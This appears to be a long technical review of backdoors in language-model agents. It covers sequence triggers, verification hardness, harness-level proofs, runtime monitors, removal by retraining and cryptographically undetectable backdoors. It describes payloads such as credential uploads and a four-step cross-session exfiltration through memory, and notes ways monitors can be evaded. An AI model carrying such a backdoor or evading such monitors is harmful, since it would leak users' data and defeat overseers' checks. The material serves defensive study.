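Each block contains a binary number, a letter and a separator. At every separator, the transformer attends to the previous separator and checks that the number has gone up by exactly one. It also checks that the letters follow each other in an allowed order. The text stores the count, so the transformer only has to verify one step at a time. A language model backdoor that reads its progress from the transcript works in a similar way.

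With 4-bit numbers, the shortest accepted text has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. With 8-bit numbers, it has 256 blocks of ten, or 2,560 symbols. If each symbol were one token, the 8-bit version would fit in a context of 4,096 tokens, but the 9-bit version would not. The researchers stack such counters in rows to build transformers whose size grows modestly with a number n, but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^n) symbols.

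They conclude that deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, so any algorithm needs exponential memory in the worst case. Deciding whether two transformers behave identically is equally hard. Even with a perfect golden model, proving in general that the suspect matches it would therefore be infeasible in the worst case.

Two features of this result limit how far it applies to real agents. Each attention step in these transformers reads from exactly one position, while real models blend information from many. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave that case to later work. The hardest examples also need inputs far longer than any context window, and a trigger that does not fit in the context cannot fire from the transcript. The researchers suggest looking for classes of transformer that cannot encode such large counters, since these might be easier to verify.

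### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Results like these can lose their support if an assumption they rest on turns out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical conditions, takes exponential time, was refuted in October 2026. OpenAI released a refutation that its AI produced, with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), after one of its Claude models found the core algorithm.

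At least one lower bound for neural network verification depended on this hypothesis. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) considers how hard it is to decide whether a feed-forward network ever gives a positive output. Let N be the length of the problem's description, ℓ the number of layers and d the number of inputs. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm could have a running time in which the exponent of N grows more slowly than (ℓ + d)². That argument no longer works, so a faster algorithm may exist.

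The transformer results still hold. Sälzer and colleagues derive undecidability from a tiling problem, which asks whether square tiles with coloured edges can fill a region so that neighbouring edges match. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove EXPSPACE-hardness from another tiling problem, and the need for exponential memory follows from an established theorem. They also estimate that the problem takes doubly exponential time. This estimate relies on unproved assumptions, but they concern problems thought to be much harder than 3-SAT. The NP and co-NP results rule out a fast general method only if P differs from NP, which is still an open question.

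The new 3-SAT algorithms don't obviously help with a language model either. Their running time depends on the number of variables in the formula, and the formula needs variables for the model's intermediate results as well as its input. A 4,096-token input is about 61,000 bits, but a model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 29 trillion multiplications to process it. An algorithm could therefore take much less than exponential time in the size of the formula and still take longer than trying every input.

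### Memory without a limit

Persistent memory makes such a proof harder in theory. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, when connected to an external memory it could read and write, exactly simulated a universal Turing machine without any change to its weights. A universal Turing machine is a simple device that can run any computer program if it has enough memory.

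Suppose a backdoored agent with unlimited memory follows a program stored in that memory and delivers the payload when the program finishes. Deciding whether the payload ever appears then requires deciding whether the program finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Reachability is therefore undecidable for such agents, even though the model alone is finite.

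Real storage is finite, so in principle it is always possible to determine whether any conversation reaches the trigger. But even 25 kilobytes of notes, the amount that Anthropic's coding agent may load at the start of a session, can have about 10^60,000 different contents, which is far too many to check one by one. A harness that lets the model write only a few fixed kinds of entry would help more with a proof than one that only limits the size of its notes.

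### Proving things about a learned model

If the real agent is too complicated to check directly, a tester can build a simpler model of its behaviour and check that. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) do this in *Pro2Guard*, a system that monitors agents as they run. It sorts an agent's situations into a small number of symbolic states and counts how often one follows another in recorded runs. These counts produce a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. A model checker then calculates the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state, and the system intervenes when this exceeds a threshold. In tests with household agents, it intervened early on up to 93.6% of unsafe tasks.

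Those hazards showed up in the recorded runs, but a planted trigger is meant to stay out of them. For example, a tester might record 10,000 ordinary sessions of an agent with five states: waiting, working, answered, armed and leaking. The agent becomes armed only when a message contains a secret string, and it starts leaking when it next has network tools.

| Move | When it happens | Times recorded |
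|---|---|---|
| Waiting to working | 30% of requests | 3,000 |
| Waiting to answered | 70% of requests | 7,000 |
| Working to answered | Always | 3,000 |
| Waiting to armed | The secret string appears | 0 |
| Armed to leaking | Network tools are available | 0 |

The learned chain has only three states, and "leaking" is not one of them. A model checker will correctly prove that the chain's probability of leaking is exactly zero, but that result is wrong for the agent. Adding a "leaking" state by hand leaves the probability at zero, because no recorded move leads to it.

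The tester could avoid estimates of zero by adding one imaginary observation of every possible move. The estimated chance of going straight from waiting to leaking would then be 1 in 10,005. A clean agent with the same records would get the same figure, so the figure reflects the tester's assumption and not the backdoor.

The choice of symbolic states can hide a backdoor even when the records include its trigger. If the tester distinguishes states only by the tool in use, an armed agent waiting for a message looks the same as an unarmed one. The chain averages the two and predicts that every waiting agent has a slight chance of leaking.

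A tester can do better by choosing inputs instead of recording ordinary use. Chow's W-method, published in 1978, produces tests that are certain to reveal any difference between a known finite-state machine and a real system, provided that the real system is deterministic and has at most k more states than the known machine. The tests must follow each known move with every possible sequence of up to k inputs. With 1,000 kinds of input and three extra states, there are about a billion sequences for each move, so the guarantee requires the exhaustive search that the abstraction was supposed to avoid.

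### Treating the model as an adversary

The harness is ordinary software with explicit rules, so it is much more like the circuits that model checkers handle well. A proof about the harness can leave out the model's weights by assuming that the model may issue any request at any time. If no sequence of requests leads to a forbidden result, no trigger can produce one.

The cross-session attack by Dai and colleagues shows why such a proof is worth having. Their agent never has file tools and network tools in the same session, which sounds like a sensible precaution. Suppose the harness enforces it with a label: reading a private file marks the session as private, a private session may not send anything to the network, and each new session starts unmarked. A model checker that allows arbitrary requests would find a violation in four steps:

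1. The model reads a private file.
2. It writes the contents to persistent memory.
3. A new, unmarked session begins, and the harness loads the memory.
4. The model sends the contents to the network.

A three-step search would miss this flaw. Giving the memory a label too fixes it. Induction can then show that any session or memory containing private data always has a label. This is true at the start, when there is no private data anywhere, and each event keeps it true.

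| Event | What the repaired harness does | Why the statements still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads a private file | Labels the session | The session contains private data and has its label |
| The model writes to memory | Labels the memory if the session has a label | Private data can only come from a labelled session |
| A new session loads the memory | Labels the session if the memory has a label | Private data can only come from a labelled memory |
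| The model asks to send something | Refuses if the session has a label | An unlabelled session has no private data to send |

The proof needs only four yes-or-no facts: whether the session and the memory contain private data, and whether each has a label. These facts have at most 16 combinations, which can be checked by hand without knowing the trigger string. The proof holds for any number of sessions, so an attacker gains nothing by making the backdoor wait longer.

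*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system along these lines. One model writes a short program to carry out the user's request. Another model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material such as incoming emails. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security policies before every tool call. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. It also used nearly three times as many tokens.

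CaMeL is designed to stop malicious text from taking over a clean model. If the weights contain a backdoor, the planning model may write a malicious program itself, so separating the two models no longer protects the agent. The policy checks still apply, because ordinary software carries them out. An organisation worried about tampered weights would need policies strict enough to be safe even when the plan is malicious, and these would probably block more legitimate work than the measured seven points. In the example above, one private file in memory stops every later session from using the network until someone clears the memory or approves an exception.

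The guarantee also depends on a complete list of the ways data can leave the system. A web search can carry private data in its query, and a reply can contain a link that sends data to another site when the user's browser loads it. If the harness treats either as harmless, the proof is still valid for the actions it lists, but data can still escape. Bugs in the harness are a similar risk, although testers can examine its code far more easily than the model's weights.

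Such a proof doesn't detect the backdoor. It doesn't depend on the model, so it applies equally to a tampered model and a clean one. The tampered model may keep requesting the forbidden action, which the harness will keep blocking. Some payloads need no forbidden action. The shortened answers from Lu and colleagues' backdoor and the investment tip from Salem and colleagues' time bomb are ordinary replies to the user, which the harness has to let through.

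## Can a backdoor be noticed or disabled without finding its trigger?

Chip engineers can deal with a trojan without finding its trigger, either by measuring the current its dormant logic draws or by altering the chip's inputs so that the trigger never completes. Both methods have counterparts for agents. Monitoring tool calls reliably catches some payloads, and ending conversations early defeats triggers that count turns, but no single measure stops every sequence trigger researchers have built.

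### The current that a dormant trojan draws

A node in a chip draws a small pulse of current whenever it switches between 0 and 1. A trojan's nodes do this too, even when its trigger is only partly satisfied. For example, when a trojan's 3-bit counter goes from 3 to 4, all three bits change (011 to 100), although the payload may still be several steps away. Engineers call such physical signs side channels.

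The difficulty is that the rest of the chip switches as well. Huang, Bhunia and Mishra, in *Scalable Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Side Channel Analysis*, adapted MERO to this problem. MERO makes each rare node take its rare value N times. Their method, MERS, makes each rare node switch to its rare value N times, which depends on two successive test vectors instead of one. It then reorders the vectors to keep the rest of the circuit quiet, because detection depends on a ratio:

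relative switching = (extra switches caused by the trojan) ÷ (switches in the clean circuit)

Lyu and Mishra, in *Efficient Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Side Channel Analysis*, give an example of a five-input circuit with a trojan attached to two rare nodes. When the input changes from 11100 to 10100, four nodes switch in the clean circuit and seven in the one with the trojan, an increase of 75%. If 1,000 nodes switched in the clean circuit, the same three extra switches would be an increase of only 0.3%.

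Lyu and Mishra report that MERS typically left the ratio below 3%, which is too low because noise and manufacturing differences between chips amount to 7% to 17%. With a detection threshold of 10%, MERS caught fewer than 1% of 1,000 random trojans. Lyu and Mishra's own method was about 30 times as sensitive and caught most of them. It starts from a vector generated by MERO and searches for a second vector that differs in only a few bits, so most of the circuit does not switch. Both methods need a clean design for comparison, and Lyu and Mishra counted switches in simulation instead of measuring current in real chips.

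### What an agent does before the payload

Measuring electric current is probably of little use for finding a backdoor in a language model; monitoring an agent's actions is more useful. The backdoor changes the values of existing weights without adding components, and a standard model performs the same multiplications whatever those values are.

Some sequence-triggered backdoors leave visible signs before their triggers are complete, such as a random string in memory or invisible characters in an answer, but the backdoor that waits for the ninth turn doesn't have to leave any.

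Reducing background activity should help with agents too. One odd memory write is easy to overlook in a session with 200 tool calls, but any memory write is suspicious when the task is to add two numbers. A tester could therefore include many simple tasks that need no tools and log every call the agent makes. This is an inference from the chip results, and the method would work only if the simple task still contained the part of the trigger that causes the odd action.

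### Comparing an agent's actions with its reasoning

Many agents write out a thought before each action. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li et al.) describes ReAgent, a defence that uses these thoughts to look for two kinds of inconsistency.

At each step, ReAgent uses the agent's own model to check whether the action fits the thought. Suppose a user asks the agent to find every occurrence of "error" in a file. If the thought is about locating the file but the action deletes other files, ReAgent raises an alarm. An attacker could avoid this by making the thought mention the deletion too. Once the task is over, ReAgent therefore also uses the model to reconstruct the user's request from the thoughts alone. The reconstructed request would then include a deletion that the user never asked for.

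Li and colleagues tested ReAgent on agents that manage files, edit databases or shop online, with triggers such as the word "update". ReAgent missed the malicious action in 2% to 48% of triggered cases, depending on the task and model, and flagged 3% to 24% of harmless runs. It did best on database agents and worst on a shopping agent based on Llama 3 8B. With GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, it missed 12% of malicious actions and flagged 6% of harmless runs. In one comparison, asking the model to explain its judgements cut false alarms from 38% to 6%.

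The shopping agent is a hard case because its payload, choosing Adidas whenever the user asks for sneakers, is consistent with both the thought and the request. Another weakness is that the reconstruction happens after the task, so it can detect a deletion but not prevent it.

Neither check depends on the trigger, so both should also apply to sequence triggers, although Li and colleagues tested only single keywords. However, if ReAgent asked its question at the end of a nine-turn conversation, the turn-count backdoor might replace the verdict with its fixed reply. Asking in a fresh session would avoid this, and asking a different, trusted model would be even safer.

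### Checking tool calls before they run

A backdoored agent can leave the payload out of its account of its own work. Pallakonda and colleagues tested SilentCall, the backdoor that uploads a user's credentials after a certain date. In the main tests, they found no reply that mentioned the upload. When the untampered base model was given the same call in its history, it mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time.

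They therefore built a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. A small classifier labels the call safe, warning or critical, using only the call itself. Critical calls go to a language model, which checks the conversation to determine whether the user's request justifies the call.

| Monitor | Payloads caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0.004 seconds |
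| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 0.52 seconds |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1.99 seconds |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 0.66 seconds |

The perfect scores come from a single upload command placed in thousands of conversations, so they show that the monitor catches this command in varied contexts, but they don't test whether it catches other payloads. At a false-alarm rate of 1.73% per call, a harmless session of 100 calls has about an 83% chance of at least one false alarm, if the calls are independent. With GPT-5 nano as the judge, the chance is still 49%.

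The monitor doesn't need the trigger, so it should catch the same upload whether a date or a chain of events sets it off. A payload spread over several innocent-looking calls would be harder to catch. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes such a theft, disguised as ordinary searches. The attacker's answers to these searches can influence later turns, so more information leaks as the conversation continues. Pallakonda and colleagues note that several existing filters failed to stop this attack. The theft that Dai and colleagues describe is spread over separate sessions, so each call may look reasonable to a judge that reads only the current conversation. The rule from the previous section that labels private data in memory doesn't have this weakness, because the label persists between sessions.

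### Making the backdoor leak

Pallakonda and colleagues also tested whether the payload would appear without the trigger if they raised the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. At a temperature of 2.0, well above normal use, the backdoored models made the malicious upload on 2.1% to 4.1% of ordinary requests. A comparison model trained on the same conversations without the payload never did. If a model makes the upload on 2% of requests, a tester needs 149 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

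This test is easy to run for anyone who has the weights, but the tester has to recognise the payload. Pallakonda and colleagues searched for the exact upload command. They suggest that their classifier could recognise the payload when the command is unknown, but they haven't tested it on other payloads. The backdoor that only shortens its answers would be even harder to recognise, because random sampling already changes the length and quality of every answer.

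The results don't show whether a sequence-triggered backdoor would leak as readily. SilentCall's trigger has only one condition, so an ordinary request is one step away from meeting it. A backdoor with three conditions might need a larger perturbation to leak. In the cross-session theft, an empty session is most likely to leak the first memory write, since there is no stolen data to send yet. A tester could write transcripts that end at different stages of a conversation and sample from each at high temperature.

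Another test by Pallakonda and colleagues measures how far fine-tuning has moved a model's weights from those of its base model, and compares this with a clean model trained in the same way. The largest shift in any one block of weights was 2.20 times as large in the backdoored model as in the clean one at 4 billion parameters, and 1.46 times as large at 8 billion. The tester needs to know how the publisher trained the model, and a dishonest publisher can misstate that. Pallakonda and colleagues did not measure how inaccurate the publisher's description can be before the comparison fails.

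### Preventing a chip's trigger from completing

*Silencing Hardware Backdoors* (Waksman and Sethumadhavan, 2011) proposes leaving the trojan in place and altering the chip's inputs so that the trigger never appears. A trojan that gets through testing must have stayed dormant on every input the testers tried, so it should stay dormant in use if the chip receives only similar inputs. The paper considers three kinds of trigger.

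A time bomb goes off after a set number of clock ticks. Suppose testers have run the chip for 1,048,576 ticks without trouble. In use, the chip can briefly cut power to each untrusted part at intervals shorter than that, which erases everything in the part's registers, including any hidden counter. A bomb with a shorter delay would have gone off during testing, so any remaining bomb never reaches its count. Before each cut, the chip saves its place in the current program to main memory so that the program can continue. Waksman and Sethumadhavan argue that a bomb can't save its count there, because testing has already shown that the chip writes to memory correctly during this period.

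A trojan's trigger may instead be a single value, such as a memory address. Many parts of a chip only move values around, so a small trusted circuit can mix each value with random bits on the way in and reverse the change on the way out. The trojan then receives only random-looking values. If it fired on 1% of these, its chance of staying dormant through 10,000 test cycles would be 0.99^10,000, or less than 10^−43.

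When an untrusted part performs a calculation, the chip must disguise the inputs in a way it can undo in the result. For example, to square a number x, the chip can choose a random number y, have the part square xy, and divide the result by y². Where no such disguise works, Waksman and Sethumadhavan recommend using several versions of the part by different designers and constantly comparing their results.

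The chip changes the order of its memory operations or inserts dummy reads to disrupt triggers that need a sequence of values. A trojan triggered by 21 particular inputs would have to work even with a dummy read at any of 22 positions, and each additional sequence that triggers it makes it more likely to fire during random tests.

In simulations of seven benchmark programs, these measures together slowed the processor by just under 0.9% on average. They don't stop a time bomb that goes off at random, since a reset doesn't change its chance of firing at the next tick. Imeson, Nejati and colleagues later studied such timers in *Non-Deterministic Timers for Hardware Trojan Activation* (2016). An agent's sampling provides randomness, so a backdoor that fires on a small random share of calls would also survive every reset.

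### The same measures in an agent

An agent's harness can start a fresh context after a few turns, paraphrase incoming text, and rewrite or reorder the stored history. The table gives the likely effect of these changes on six triggers that researchers have built. Most entries are inferences from how the triggers work, not measurements.

| Trigger | Fresh context every few turns | Paraphrase | Rewritten or reordered history |
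|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth turn of a conversation | Stops it if the limit is eight turns or fewer | No effect | Reordering has no effect; merging turns lowers the count |
| Two phrases in separate messages | Stops it if the phrases fall in different contexts | Stops it if either phrase disappears | Reordering has no effect |
| Three triggers in order while shopping | Stops it if the reset falls between steps | May stop it if it covers the shop's pages too | Hard to apply, because each page follows from the agent's last action |
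| A string, then file tools, then network tools | No effect while memory persists | Stops it if the string disappears from the first request | Stops it if the string or recorded step disappears from memory |
| Eight signs of business trouble | No effect if the user pastes in earlier answers | May remove the hidden characters, but not the signs of trouble | Reordering has no effect |
| A date | No effect | No effect unless it changes the date | No effect |

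Reordering is the least useful of these, because the conditions for most of the triggers can be met in any order. Dummy messages could even do harm, since each one would bring a turn counter closer to its target.

Resets are more promising, but users will want the agent to remember what they were doing. The harness could carry a summary into the new context, but if the suspect model writes it, the model may record the trigger's progress there. Waksman and Sethumadhavan can rule this out for a chip because a memory write is either correct or incorrect, but a summary can take many acceptable forms, so testing can't show that it carries nothing extra. The harness could instead have a trusted model write the summary, or save only a few fixed facts, such as the task name and the files involved.

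Paraphrasing hides less of a message than random bits do because the agent still has to understand it. For example, a faithful paraphrase of a request for sneakers still mentions sneakers. When Li and colleagues had the agent rephrase each request before acting on it, their backdoors still succeeded in 46% to 99% of cases.

A defense closer to the chip's method is possible for text that the agent only needs to copy. A harness could replace a customer's account number with a random placeholder and put the real number back when the agent makes a tool call. A trigger hidden in the number would then never reach the model. This substitution would not help if the agent had to reason about the number, or if the trigger were in the request itself.

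### Defences against the turn counter

Lu and colleagues tested seven defences on the backdoor that fires from the ninth turn. Two of them change the user's words. ONION deletes words that make a sentence unusually hard to predict, and back-translation translates a message into another language and back. The backdoor still succeeded in 95% to nearly 100% of cases, as expected, since the trigger doesn't depend on the words.

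Changes to the weights did little better. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, left the success rate at 87% to 99%. Pruning reduced it to 52% on the only model the pruning tool supported, but also lowered that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 46% to 35%.

Only a complete change to the conversation layout brought the backdoor's success rate below 5%, but it lowered the clean model's MMLU score by 47.4%. Lu and colleagues also tried changing the layout in only 60% of conversations. The backdoor then succeeded in 39% to 46% of all cases, roughly matching the 40% of conversations left unchanged, so this approach protects only the conversations it alters.

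They did not test limiting conversations to eight turns, which would stop this trigger without lowering the quality of the first eight answers. An organisation that didn't know what limit to set could use the length of the longest conversation it had tested.

### A correction while the model writes

An older defence leaves both the conversation and the weights alone. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, a version of their paper on phrases split between two messages, changed how the model chooses each token of its answer. A model's layers process text in order, and the usual final step can turn an intermediate layer's output into token probabilities too. Their method, decayed contrastive decoding, picks whichever of the last eight layers differs most from the final prediction and scores each token by

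log(final probability) − log(intermediate probability)

Suppose the payload's first word has a probability of 0.5 at the final layer and 0.4 at the intermediate layer, while a normal word has 0.4 and 0.1. Dividing the final probability by the intermediate one gives 1.25 for the payload word and 4 for the normal word, so the normal word ranks higher. The correction weakens as the answer gets longer, because applying it throughout made ordinary answers worse and a model that has begun an answer normally tends to continue it normally.

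The method reduced the attack's success rate to as low as 0.35%, according to the abstract, and the introduction describes a fall from 89% to 3%. It also needs no extra runs of a model, whereas ONION needs one for each word. Tong and colleagues estimate that filtering their training data with ONION would have taken about six times as long as the fine-tuning.

However, the score helps only if the payload is already visible at the intermediate layer. If the payload's word had a probability of just 0.05 there, its ratio would be 10 and the correction would favour it. The payload in the experiments was also a refusal, which starts at the first word of the answer. SilentCall's upload usually comes later, as an addition to a legitimate tool call, and the correction might have faded by then.

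### Removing a backdoor by further training

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data rarely removes these backdoors. After such fine-tuning, the turn-counter backdoor still succeeded 95% to 97% of the time in three models and 71% in the fourth. Li and colleagues trained a backdoored database agent on 3,000 ordinary conversations, three times over, and the backdoor still succeeded 93% of the time.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which the defender trains a second backdoor, with a known trigger and payload, into the suspect model and then trains it away, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear with it. They tried this on an agent based on Qwen3-8B, with triggers such as a place name, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal style.

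In 115 experiments, adding the defender's second backdoor was enough to erase the original about 56% of the time. Among the rest, the original survived in 15 experiments, survived in part in 10, and changed in 19 so that its trigger set off the defender's payload. Those counts add up to 44, but a 56% rate leaves about 51, so about seven experiments are unaccounted for. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original payload never survived intact.

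Removing the second backdoor through training also removed most of what remained of the original one. Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of training examples. With examples of the agent doing its task despite the known trigger, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. With examples of the agent pointing out the trigger and refusing the malicious action, it fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The first kind lowered performance on normal tasks by about four percentage points.

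An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. In that case, adding the defender's backdoor erased only 36% of the original backdoors, though training the defender's backdoor away still brought 19 of 21 originals below 5%. Even after a successful removal, traces of the original trigger could still be detected with a method for reading the model's internal activity.

These rates are much better than those for ordinary fine-tuning, but all of the triggers could appear in a single context. If the finding about matching types extends to sequences, a defender worried about turn counters should add and remove a turn counter, and one worried about cross-session theft should do the same with a trigger stored in memory. That experiment has not been done. The defender also has no direct way to check whether the treatment worked. Huang and colleagues could test the original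 triggers because they knew them, but an organisation with a downloaded model would see the same normal behaviour before and after the treatment.

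## Are there backdoors that no test can find?

Cryptographers have proved that, if modern cryptography is sound, an attacker can give a model a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will trigger, even if the tester has a clean copy of the model for comparison. The proof covers only backdoors that use a cryptographic check built into the model. Most of the backdoors that researchers have planted in language models are instead learned from poisoned training examples.

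### A trigger that only the attacker can sign

A digital signature scheme uses a secret key and a matching public key. The owner of the secret key can sign any message by computing a string of bits, the signature, from the message and the key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature. In a secure scheme, nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature in feasible time, even after seeing signatures on many other messages.

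*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses digital signatures as triggers. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm adds a check for whether one part of an application is a valid signature of another part. If it is, the check overrides the model and approves the loan. The firm can then sell customers tiny changes to their applications, such as different last digits in the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

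The bank can't find such an application by testing, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose a fast program could find an input on which the backdoored model and the clean model differ.
2. The models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so the program must have found one.
3. The check uses only the public key, so anyone with that key and the clean model could build the same backdoored model.
4. They could run the program on it and read off a valid signature without ever having the secret key.
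5. That would be a forgery, which a secure scheme rules out, so no such program exists.

The argument holds however the program chooses its tests. The program can learn from earlier answers, use a golden model or read the weights, and it still won't find an input that triggers the backdoor. A tester who reads the weights might notice the check, because Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it. The tester would then know that someone had tampered with the model, but still couldn't trigger the backdoor.

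Catching one attack would help only a little, because an organisation that logged a signed message could replay it to confirm the backdoor but couldn't sign a different message. Goldwasser and colleagues also found that most natural versions of the check survive further training by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights.

### What "undetectable" means

Let D be any test that outputs 1 if it judges a model to be backdoored and 0 otherwise. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every D that runs in a feasible time, the difference

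|Pr[D outputs 1 on a backdoored model] − Pr[D outputs 1 on a clean model]|

is negligible. "Feasible" means that the running time grows at most as a power of the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any power of that parameter. In the black-box version of the definition, D can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In the white-box version, D also receives the weights.

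Suppose that the best way to forge a signature is to guess among 2¹²⁸ possibilities. A tester who ran a trillion tests a second for a billion years would have about a one in ten billion chance of success.

The definition covers only attempts to find the backdoor before the attacker uses it. A harness that stops private data from leaving the system will still stop it when the trigger carries a valid signature.

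### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

An organisation that downloads a model has its weights, so the white-box version matters more here. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, where the trainer picks the first layer's weights at random and trains only the last layer. The attacker picks the random weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern and otherwise follows the training procedure. For one kind of network, telling this distribution from the usual one is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

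A standard language model is different because training repeatedly changes the weights in all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random weights could survive this training.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended white-box undetectability to deeper networks, with restrictions. The first layer must be random and fixed, and must output fewer numbers than it takes in. The later layers must not stretch or shrink the differences between inputs too much. The attacker knows a secret list of numbers that they can add to any input with hardly any effect on the output, although the new input may look very different. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

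Even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester tell these backdoored models from honest ones. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the statistical distance between the two kinds of model is about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 numbers compressed into 100, the distance is about 0.1, and a tester guessing which kind they had would be right at most 55% of the time. Honest models also contain pairs of inputs that look alike to the model, but the attacker knows how to find them in a backdoored one. The result is mathematically strong but narrow, because making two inputs look alike does not show that an attacker can make an agent upload a user's files.

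Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 construction that covers some language models. It relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals almost nothing beyond what the program does. They consider the construction far from practical. It also requires even the models without a backdoor to contain scrambled circuits.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) worked directly with transformers in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They wrote cryptographic functions into the weights, according to Kaneko (2026) in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. A backdoor is unelicitable if a tester can read every weight and still can't find an input that produces the payload. This is weaker than white-box undetectability, because the tester may still be able to see that the weights are unusual.

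### Do the new weaknesses in cryptography matter?

All these results assume that certain problems have no fast solution, and AI has recently overturned several such assumptions. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that a new discovery affected algorithms currently in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). If one of these algorithms is a signature scheme, it may become possible to forge signatures and so trigger a backdoor that relies on it.

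The black-box theorem holds as long as some secure signature scheme exists. Cryptographers can build one from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. That attack rules out HAWK as a safe basis for a backdoor, but not other schemes. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect the theorem either, because forgery can be infeasible without taking exponential time.

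The white-box results are more vulnerable because each depends on a particular kind of problem. One kind, lattice problems, also underlies much of the new cryptography intended to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say that their findings don't affect the US standards for this cryptography. Anthropic had separately published a theoretical quantum attack on such cryptography, but the NCSC said it was not a threat (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*), so the lattice assumption still stands.

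### Backdoors learned from poisoned examples

Kaneko proves that an attacker can't get this kind of protection by poisoning alone. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, and the rule affects training only through the labels on the examples. If the trained model applies the rule correctly to new inputs, the training procedure must have learned it from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same procedure, so the attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for any defender to learn.

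Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's models classified 85% to 93% correctly. Under a hard rule, which used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both the backdoored models and the defender's models did no better than guessing on new lists. The backdoored models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, because they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

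Another experiment used a backdoor closer to a sequence trigger, which fired only when all of its strings, up to ten, appeared in one message, in any order. The attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples, however many strings the trigger had. When the defender had to find likely triggers with an existing search method, they needed roughly three times as many examples for three to eight strings, and with ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

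The main gap in the argument is that the defender needs examples of the trigger. If the rule is "the message contains this random 20-character string", a few examples would reveal it, but a tester has almost no chance of guessing one. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues can sometimes supply examples. Kaneko's proof also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly, which anyone who publishes a model can do.

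### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance might still recognise it in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks a clean function f from an agreed class, such as all networks of a certain size.
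2. A random draw from the inputs determines the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but may disagree on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to decide which it is. They can read the function's full description.

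The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could make the clean and backdoored cases look exactly alike.

The main theorem uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If the defender has unlimited computing power, their best chance of winning is

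max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is far smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and only then.

The defender draws several random samples of inputs, labels them with the suspect function and learns a new function from each sample. The samples will mostly miss the few inputs that the backdoor affects, so the new functions should give the clean answer on the trigger. If most of them give a different answer from the suspect function on an input, the defender rejects that input. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the chance of a mistake is provably at most about 1.5%.

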